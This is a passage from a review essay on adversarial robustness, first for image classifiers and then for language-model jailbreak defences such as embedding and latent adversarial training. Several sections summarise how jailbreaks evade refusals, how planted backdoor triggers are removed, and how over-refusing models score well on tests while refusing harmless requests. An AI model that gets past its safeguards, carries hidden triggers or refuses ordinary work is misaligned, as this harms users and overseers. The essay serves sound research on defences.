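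The idea of training on the worst case did carry over. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave 69.2% accuracy under the worst transformation, compared with 58.9% for training on random ones. On ImageNet the same two methods gave 52.8% and 32.9%. Taking a vote over the network's predictions on several transformed copies of each test image raised the best CIFAR-10 result to 82%. These results support part of the bedrock claim by Mangal and colleagues, although each new set of changes requires training a new network.

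### Several kinds of change at once

When robustness to one kind of change doesn't bring robustness to others, training against all of them together can still fail completely. Tramèr and Boneh proved this using the synthetic data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the worked example with 900 weak features, suppose an attacker may choose between an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and an L1 budget of 2. Under L-infinity, the attacker can subtract 0.2 from every weak feature of a positive example, which makes those features look negative and leaves the strong one at +1. Under L1, the attacker can use the whole budget to move the strong feature of a negative example from −1 to +1, while the weak ones still look negative. The two results look exactly alike, so any classifier that gets the positive example right gets the negative one wrong. Its average error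 over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity changes and rotations. A classifier can withstand small pixel changes by relying on the strong feature if it sits at a known place in the image, but an attacker who can move that feature can hide it among the weak ones.

The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity and L1 attacks, and to 8.7% when the alternative to L-infinity was rotations and shifts. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. Specialized networks set a ceiling of 66.2% for the L-infinity and L1 pair, so the network trained on both was about five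 points below it. MNIST was harder. A network trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together reached only about 50%, partly because it learned the same thresholds, which kept the attacks used in training from exposing its weaknesses. Tramèr and Boneh also cite work by Kang and colleagues on ImageNet, where networks trained under one of these three norms were not robust under the others.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half of each budget. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples suggests that mixing should gain the attacker nothing over the stronger of the two changes alone. If the full L-infinity budget lowers a linear classifier's score by A and the full L1 budget lowers it by B, then half of each lowers it by (A + B)/2, which is never more than the larger of A and B. This argument doesn't cover rotation, which moves features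 around instead of adding to them, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing in a rotation can make the attack stronger even against a linear classifier.

The CIFAR-10 results roughly followed this pattern. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts reduced it from 65.7% to 56.0%. An explanation from work on small perturbations thus helped predict which attacks outside a single norm ball would be dangerous, even though the robustness itself had not transferred.

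### Noise, fog and contrast

Most images that cause errors in a deployed classifier are blurred, noisy or badly lit, with no attacker involved. CIFAR-10-C applies many such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at several levels of severity. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on its noisy images and many of its blurred ones but lowered it on images with fog or altered contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.66% for an ordinary network and 55.29% for an adversarially trained one.

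*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traced this pattern to spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, but the content of photographs is mostly low-frequency, so noise is a high-frequency corruption by comparison.

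Yin and colleagues tested each network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to the test images, each with an L2 size of 4. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network tolerated high frequencies far better than the ordinary network but did worse at the lowest. When they added stronger noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

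They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network that had no adversarial training. This network also did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, which is good evidence that the pattern is caused by the frequencies a network relies on, whatever made it rely on them. The norm ball may explain the preference for low frequencies. Photographs contain little energy at high frequencies, so a small perturbation can overwrite fine detail much more easily than broad shapes. Prach and Lampert found label information in the low-variance directions of CIFAR-10, which are vulnerable for the same reason.

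Frequency does not fully explain robustness to image corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image alterations that other researchers had selected for accuracy on ordinary images, worked better. It helped with nearly all the corruptions and gave the best result on CIFAR-10-C at the time.

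In the same paper, a network given only the high frequencies of ImageNet pictures reached more than 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in the filtered pictures. Yin and colleagues thought that these patterns were probably related to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The Distill comment that called for a broader notion of robustness also drew on this experiment. It argued that networks fail whenever the superficial patterns they rely on change, and that an adversarial perturbation is just the worst case of such a change. On this view, adversarial training makes a network rely on different superficial patterns rather than making it robust in general.

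In their joint reply, Engstrom and colleagues fully agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small subset of the changes a network should withstand. They said their aim was to show that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and that finding more families of such patterns would strengthen the case. This is a good defence of the 2019 experiments, which did not depend on robustness carrying over to other kinds of change. It doesn't support the broader idea that adversarial training leaves a network with the features people use, because such a network should not lose 30 points when the contrast drops.

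### New photographs and video frames

Every change discussed so far is one a researcher made to an existing image. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to such changes helps with unmodified photographs from a new source. They tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with some treatment meant to make them more robust, under 213 conditions.

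A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, so raw accuracy on them is a misleading measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues first used the untreated models to work out what accuracy on the new images to expect from a given standard accuracy. They defined a model's effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from its standard accuracy.

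A treatment could raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both the standard and the new images, so they also measured relative robustness, the treated model's accuracy on the new images minus that of the same model without the treatment. Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on standard images and 60% on new ones. The treated version scores 60% and 52%, and an untreated model with 60% standard accuracy would be expected to score 45% on the new images. The treated model's effective robustness is +7 points (52 − 45), but its relative robustness is −8 (52 − 60), so the ordinary model is the better choice for the new images.

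Standard accuracy closely predicted how well models did on newly collected photographs. These test sets included ImageNetV2, which repeated the original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which showed objects in a variety of scenes. Most treatments, including adversarial training, gave little or no effective robustness on them. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, but they gained only about one to two points, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing.

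Adversarially trained models did stand out on video, where a classifier may get one frame right and the next wrong even though the two look almost identical to people. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame within a short stretch, which is probably the closest natural equivalent to a norm ball. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video datasets, so the consistency they learned inside the ball extended to natural changes of a similar kind. But their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for models of one standard design, because the accuracy they had lost to begin with outweighed this gain.

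Mangal and colleagues cite more favourable results. In papers from 2019 and 2020, better norm-bounded robustness came with better robustness to other attacks. They also cite AdvProp, a 2020 method by Xie and colleagues that improves image recognition by using adversarial examples as extra training data. These findings are compatible with the failures. Adversarial training helps with noise, many kinds of blur and small differences between video frames, so a test of such changes will show a gain. AdvProp is evidence that adversarial examples are useful for training, not that a robust network stays robust under new conditions.

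All the networks in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier. Current vision models are trained on far more images, and more data was the only thing that repeatedly helped in Taori and colleagues' tests, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

### When the copied label is wrong

Gilmer and colleagues explain why enlarging the ball to include attacks from outside it would not have stopped their background attack. The altered digits were so far from the originals in every norm that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, and label propagation would fail.

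This can happen at budgets that researchers actually use. Suppose a handwritten 4 is open at the top, and four pixels of full ink would close the gap and turn it into a 9. The change has an L1 size of 4, an L2 size of √4 = 2 and an L-infinity size of 1. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST budgets were 10 for L1, 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity. The L1 and L2 budgets therefore allow the change, and the test still counts the image as a 4. A network that answers "9", as a person would, fails the test, while one that ignores the new ink passes. Only the L-infinity budget excludes the change, because it limits the change in each pixel to 0.3.

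Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2, which shows the same problem with real images. The average of the two images is about 1.6 from each, so a network robust within a budget of 2 would have to classify it as both a 7 and a 9.

Adversarial training can make a network too insensitive to changes in its input. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 on images of digits. They altered the images enough that people saw a different digit, but the changes were small enough that some networks were provably robust to them, and those networks kept the old label. The proof guaranteed that the network's answer would not change, which is desirable only if the correct answer doesn't change either.

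Outside the ball, someone has to check the labels in another way. In Sharma and Chen's attack, the setting that fooled the network 94.5% of the time produced an average L2 change of 4.2, more than the distance between that 7 and 9, so the norm alone can't establish that the images still show the same digits. Gilmer and colleagues suggested choosing families of changes that clearly preserve the content, such as lines or altered backgrounds, and training without some of them. Accuracy on the families left out would then show whether a defence works on changes it wasn't trained on. They warned that this wouldn't settle how well the defence does against a clever attacker, but accuracy on random changes is much easier to measure reliably than accuracy at the worst point in a norm ball.

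### Is robustness in the ball necessary?

Carlini and colleagues claim that norm-bounded robustness is almost certainly necessary for robustness to realistic threats, but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, since a network with about 90% robust accuracy inside its norm ball scored 0% when only the background changed.

Robustness to an attacker who can find and submit any image in the norm ball logically requires robustness within the ball, so no experiment could refute that requirement. For attackers with fewer options, any connection between the two kinds of robustness depends on how networks happen to behave.

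Tramèr and Boneh's experiments show that a network can be robust to rotations and shifts without being robust to norm-bounded changes. An MNIST network that they trained only on rotations and shifts kept 94.6% accuracy under the worst of them, but had 0% accuracy under L-infinity changes of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network trained the same way also scored 0% under L-infinity changes. Norm-bounded robustness is therefore unnecessary for a system whose inputs vary only in angle and position. Real attackers can do more than rotate an image, as Carlini and colleagues could reply, but whether norm-bounded robustness is necessary then depends on what else those attackers can do, which a threat model should specify.

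Improving robustness in the norm ball isn't always progress, even where that robustness is necessary. A defender who expects rotated digits or severe contrast changes, but no attacker who controls individual pixels, would be better off with an ordinary network than an adversarially trained one. If the attacker can make any kind of change, the defender also needs robustness in the norm ball, but training on the other changes at the same time works much better than hoping that this robustness will carry over to them.

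## Carrying the approach over to language models

Many robustness researchers now study large language models instead of image classifiers. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer one anyway. Someone attempting a jailbreak can write anything, so there is no original input to stay close to and no obvious perturbation budget. If a decade of research on norm-bounded attacks taught general lessons, they should be of some use for language models too.

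### Two reasons for studying attacks

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr name two valid reasons for research on attacks: to study real security vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and readers to judge it by that reason. Carlini and Tramèr had both spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

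Rando and colleagues argue that a security paper can have a vague goal. Showing that people can manipulate a widely used model into producing dangerous content is valuable even if nobody can measure exactly how harmful the content is. They think researchers who want understanding would do better to pick a formal problem they can study rigorously, such as norm-bounded robustness.

This rule would stop authors from switching between the two justifications. It also qualifies Carlini's 2021 advice to attack real systems to gain new knowledge, since the 2025 paper recommends formal problems for that purpose.

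Rando and colleagues concede that norm-bounded robustness is still largely unsolved. They conclude from this that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, they have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models pose. That follows only if the scoped problem is an easier version of the vague one, which is open to doubt.

### What the norm had been doing

For images, the norm kept the correct label from changing. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because instructions for building a bomb are the wrong output whatever the prompt was. Rando and colleagues argue that this is why no meaningful bound has replaced the norm.

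Without a bound, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence will get harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone who could retrain it could make it inaccurate.

Attacks are also harder to find. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. Gradient methods such as PGD therefore work poorly on text, and people still find jailbreaks that automated searches miss. This makes defense harder too, because adversarial training needs a fast automatic attack.

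Evaluation has suffered as well. Most researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge on its own answers and withhold any it rejects, which would guarantee a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. A model that refused every request would also score perfectly, so evaluators have to measure usefulness too, and no single test set covers everything people use these models for. Because companies update their models without notice, other researchers often can't repeat a result.

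Related problems have also become less precisely defined. Unlearning once meant removing a single training example so that the model became indistinguishable from one never trained on it. Now developers want to remove all of a model's knowledge of, say, biological weapons while keeping its knowledge of biology, and there is no exact standard for success.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also argue that research on language models has lost a useful check. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool an image classifier, if necessary by substituting another image, so if a defence seemed to survive such an attacker, something was wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no special defence in place, so researchers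 can no longer learn much about either the model or the test from a failed attack.

### Smaller targets

Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and spend more of their paper on remedies. They blame much of the slow progress in image robustness on researchers chasing benchmark scores without evaluating defences rigorously, and they expect work on language models to repeat this mistake with worse consequences. They advise researchers to study whether a model resists attack separately from what it should refuse.

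One of their proposals is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to judge how harmful an output is, and the researchers know in advance that a successful input exists. A less artificial version would test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which software can detect far more reliably than harm in general. They also propose measuring different kinds of harm separately. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some models do this without any attack because their developers never trained them not to.

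These tasks have much the same appeal as the norm ball. Schwinn and colleagues give a version of the basic-science defence, holding that robustness research aims primarily at fundamental insights rather than the immediate protection of real systems. They accept that the simple tasks may not reflect how a deployed model behaves, and offer them as a complement to realistic ones.

### Perturbations that no user can type

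The norm ball is meanwhile being used again, as a training tool. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by small amounts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), the attacker perturbs every embedding in the prompt, keeping each perturbation within an L2 budget. No user could do this through a chat window, because the altered embeddings no longer correspond to any text.

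The training data pair a harmful request x with a refusal and a harmful answer. For each request, ten gradient steps find the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the harmful answer most likely. The trainer then adjusts the network to minimize

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt),

averaged over the data. The last term is there because a model trained only on the first two may learn to refuse everything. Apart from that term and the choice of a particular harmful answer as the attacker's goal, this is the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues developed for images.

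Embedding attacks appealed mainly because they were fast. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on attacks made of real text, and finding each one took 2,570 passes through the network. An embedding attack takes 20, and Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation.

Much of the protection carried over to real text. Harmful requests rewritten by another language model got past the R2D2 version of one model 40% of the time, and past the version trained with perturbations 10% of the time. A perturbation-trained version of Phi-3-mini, another small model, resisted all three main attacks on 40 requests. Repeating the training on a third model without the perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gains came from the perturbations. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss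 under a text attack, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

The gain in robustness to text attacks is striking because the budgets were only 5% to 10% of an average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart, so balls this small would normally contain no other token. The model trained in a ball with practically no text in it besides the original request, yet became more robust to text outside it. On images, robustness in one norm ball gave little protection against lines, rotations or perturbations measured in other norms. Part of the difference may be that the language models had an easier task, since they only had to learn to refuse, while an image classifier has to pick the right label from many.

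### Inside the network

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker perturbs activations deeper in the network, usually at four evenly spaced layers with a separate L2 budget for each. The reasoning is that a network represents more abstract features there, so a small perturbation can imitate the effect of many prompts. The table compares ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with the same training plus perturbations to both the embeddings and the deeper layers.

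| Llama-3-8B | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, requests rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success, automatically optimized text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

An automatic grader labeled which attacks had succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the reported successes were false positives, so the true success rates may be lower.

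Their backdoor experiment is better evidence for working inside the network. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that switches on bad behaviour. A trainer who doesn't know the phrase has little chance of finding it among all possible prompts, but can still look for activations that produce the behaviour and train against those. Without being told the triggers, Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. They scored each model's answers with a separate network that rates safer answers higher. With the trigger present, one model averaged −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 when the training included perturbations to the activations.

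Unlearning went less well. After training models to forget hazardous material, the researchers retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% if the unlearning had included perturbations. The researchers say their overall results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the mechanism behind a behaviour instead of suppressing the behaviour.

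### The price in usefulness

The first papers reported modest losses of general ability. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found larger losses when they applied embedding training to six models. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

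| Model | Success of an optimized text attack, before → after | Preferred to the reference model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |

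Every model became harder to attack and less useful, and for Mistral the loss of usefulness seems too large to accept. Some of the contrast with earlier reports comes from the choice of test. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU usually leave out the formatting that puts a model into its chat mode. Xhonneux and colleagues had already warned that a model can score well on these benchmarks and still refuse most requests in conversation.

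Better training recipes have reduced the drawbacks in some cases. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the examples on which the model did worst. They limited how far the examples' weights could move from equal, so the trainer again looks for a worst case inside a ball, now of probability distributions. On Mistral-7B, average attack success fell from 10% to 5.6%. On Zephyr-7B, attacks succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 5% to 7.5% with embedding training, and 3.9% with the reweighted version. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but passed only 65% of a test of harmless requests. The evaluation used 40 harmful requests, so one extra success can change the result for one attack by 2.5 percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

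### What the ball leaves out

Some of the robustness depended on how a request was worded. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in the training data were nearly all commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, and their own models showed the same tendency. The models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence, so changing the style could avoid a refusal.

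Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such failures by separating two sources of error. A model may be vulnerable near its training prompts, which training against attacks inside the ball addresses. It may also be vulnerable to ordinary prompts unlike any in the training set, which training inside small balls around the old prompts will not fix. A model might therefore resist an optimized attack but fail when someone rephrases or translates the request. To address this, they used a second language model to generate more varied prompts, kept 1,600 of them, and applied embedding training to those. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

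Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, see a similar narrowness when each perturbation pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, because the model then practises refusing in only one kind of situation. They search for several perturbations at once and use the nuclear norm to reward strong and varied changes to the deeper activations. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.4 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The researchers too report better resistance to jailbreaks.

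None of this work needs the norm ball to describe an attacker, and the method may not need a carefully chosen ball at all. A model should refuse a harmful request however large the perturbation, so the need to keep a label correct does not limit the budget here. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several bounds and kept the best, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a bound of 6.0. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and let the number of attack steps limit the perturbation, partly to have one less setting to tune. Research on language models has adopted the practice of training against a worst case that gradients can find, more than the norm itself.

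Later tests have also weakened some of the original claims. Rando and colleagues list training on internal perturbations among several defences that nobody can analyse in a well-defined formal way. They also note that the first evaluations of some of these defences overestimated their robustness. Nearly all the experiments used open models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they show little about how the method would work on the largest models.

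### Theory and borrowed ideas

Fu and Wang tried to explain why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against altered text. They studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to a new one. During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker changes M of the original examples by up to ρ each. Leaving out constant factors, the error is at most

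(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε shrinks the first term, so training in one space also protects in the other, at least in this model.

The formula for the trained network also implies that a larger ε shrinks every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A network that always outputs zero is immune to attack, and its error is constant. Such a network resembles a chatbot that refuses every request, which may be why the theorem is easier to reconcile with the gains in robustness than with a useful model.

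Fu and Wang also used the bound to try to design a better method, one that penalizes uneven singular values. Vicuna's preference rate recovered from 36.7% to 65.1%, though its robustness weakened slightly, while Llama-3.1's preference rate fell further, from 45.7% to 29.7%. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, so the experiments give the theory only weak support.

Two ideas from the image literature have carried over more directly. Hu and colleagues cite the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning as one reason why small sets of harmful prompts leave so much uncovered. Hu and colleagues also distinguish prompts that exploit one model from prompts that work on many models because the models learned from similar data. This is close to the distinction between bugs and non-robust features in images.

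The other idea is robust features. Fu and Wang describe theoretical work from 2025 by Kumano and others, who found that adversarially pretrained transformers rely more on robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Such a network can handle new tasks robustly without further adversarial training. If that held for full-sized language models, a developer could train a model adversarially once and reuse its robustness, but the result concerns models simple enough to analyse mathematically.

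### The case for leaving the ball behind

Rando and colleagues describe the view that problems look harder now because researchers are finally working on the real ones. Researchers could define a bounded problem for language models, for example by limiting how much of a sentence an attacker may change, but most have not, and on this view they were right not to.

Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objections to their own proposal. A deployed chatbot is usually one part of a system that also filters requests, checks answers and monitors for suspicious users. Someone who studies the model alone may never notice a weakness that arises between the parts. The discovery that rewording a request could defeat many leading models came mostly from people working on the realistic problem, not from automated attacks. New uses of AI also bring threats that nobody has defined yet, and researchers who wait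 for a formal definition will be late to address them.

These are good reasons to do both kinds of research, as Schwinn and colleagues themselves want. They are weaker reasons to give up simple problems, because the embedding work did help against attacks that people can carry out in practice. The failures with reworded requests came from too narrow a set of prompts, and researchers have since used the same perturbations on a wider set.

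A more serious difficulty for the position of Rando and colleagues is that making image classifiers robust, the older problem, may not be easier than stopping jailbreaks. They mention, without endorsing it, the argument that stopping jailbreaks is conceptually simpler, because a chatbot only has to never give certain answers, whereas a classifier must still label cats and dogs correctly under attack. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that look harmless separately, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never say and to check that it never says it.

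A defence that had no counterpart in image classification strengthens the argument somewhat. A second model can read a language model's output and block it, whereas a classifier outputs only a label, such as "cat", which doesn't reveal whether an attack has taken place. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong experimental results for such filters. The filters can be fooled, as can the judges that researchers use for evaluation. But if filters make jailbreaks rare enough for practical purposes, developers will have made progress on the vague problem without solving the formal one, which is unlikely according to the pessimistic argument.

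## What the field's record shows about toy problems

Rando and colleagues recommend formal problems because researchers can study them rigorously. The record of defences for image classifiers shows that this is only partly true of the norm ball, where a claim that a network is robust is easier to refute than to confirm. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it once. Confirming that none exists means ruling out every point in the ball, which is NP-hard. Croce and colleagues rank networks by attacks alone because proofs often give lower bounds on robustness that are much too low, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certified.

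### Defences that failed later tests

Gilmer and colleagues' count of 18 overstated defences dates from July 2018. That year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which make an attack fail without making the network robust. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

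The thresholds in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network left PGD with a gradient of zero. Rounding every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image has the same effect. An attacker can get around this by skipping the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when testing the perturbed image.

Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around all thirteen of the defences it examined. These defences came from three major conferences, and their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. The work took two months, according to *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020). The false claims were fairly quick to refute, but the refutations came only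 after the conferences had accepted the papers.

Earlier re-evaluations had mainly reported that a defence did not work. Tramèr and colleagues focused on how to find a suitable attack, so that others could do it themselves. In a 2019 keynote, Carlini had said that breaking a defence is useful but "teaching a lesson is better". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defences on their own.

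### A common test

Before RobustBench, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks and settings used to test it. Croce and colleagues replaced this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so it works even when the gradients are useless. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. For almost all the networks tested, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

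The ranking's maintainers run the AutoAttack test themselves. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result may be unreliable, and if anyone finds a stronger attack, the ranking shows the lower score. This makes an inflated score much harder to keep.

The ranking also excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. These defences tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness, and no reliable standard test exists for them. But randomness can be useful, for example in proving that a network is robust, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the ranking. They say they will lift the exclusions if a test appears. Excluding these networks helped make the problem testable, but it also narrowed an already narrow problem and steers effort towards the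 kinds of network that the ranking accepts.

### Scores since 2021

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 was 66.6% in 2021. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.7% for a network from 2023. A network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues published in 2024 reached about 74%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports robust accuracies of up to about 64% on ImageNet at 4/255. One of the strongest networks has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* also compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. Every robust network was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on unmodified images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the closest comparisons.

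In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far the score could rise. They fitted curves relating robust accuracy to computation, data and network size, and the curves level off at about 90%. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class, even though every pixel value had stayed within 8/255 of the original.

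The human study was small, so the 90% figure is rough. If it is about right, the best network is some 16 points below the ceiling rather than 26, and label propagation fails often enough at the field's most familiar budget to affect the ranking. Near the ceiling, a network could gain points only by keeping labels that people would reject.

### How reliable the ranking is

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) checked AutoAttack against a larger pool of attacks on 30 robust networks, using 1,000 images for each. These attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. The researchers can use the sizes of these perturbations to plot robust accuracy at every budget, whereas the ranking gives it at only one.

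Under L-infinity at the standard budgets, the new attacks never brought a network's robust accuracy more than half a percentage point below AutoAttack's figure, and for several networks AutoAttack was slightly stronger. But under L2 on ImageNet, the new attacks lowered one network's robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. Scionis and colleagues think L-infinity results are near saturation because researchers have used that norm so much in both attacks and training. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the check provides little evidence about defences with obfuscated gradients.

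Robust accuracy under L-infinity is now a fairly dependable measurement for the networks that RobustBench accepts. This is a real improvement in tractability since 2018, though it took years of failed defences.

The ranking of the networks is less dependable than their scores because it changes with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under L-infinity. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve, which removes the need to pick one budget but not the need to pick a norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L-infinity was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

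### How many papers

The best count of the literature is Carlini's list of all papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019, according to a reading list by Carlini (2018) that he later updated, and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries, which picked out another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The total is about 16,500, with roughly 240 new papers a month. The projection cited by Mangal and colleagues, of more than 8,000 papers by 2024, fits this growth.

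These figures overstate the effort spent on norm balls. The entries for August 2026 include *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, but also papers on hijacking robots with printed instructions, poisoning the documents that a chatbot retrieves, and jailbreaking image-to-video generators. The classifier also includes papers that it scores as only 40% likely to belong.

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers are presented as security, science or neither. The closest is a 2018 list by Gilmer and colleagues, which was not a representative sample. So the total effort is known to be large, but the share that the basic-science defence covers is unknown.

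### What attackers and practitioners do

Later studies support the security critique with evidence that Gilmer and colleagues did not have. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the records of a commercial phishing detector, which looks for fake websites that steal passwords, for adversarial examples. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

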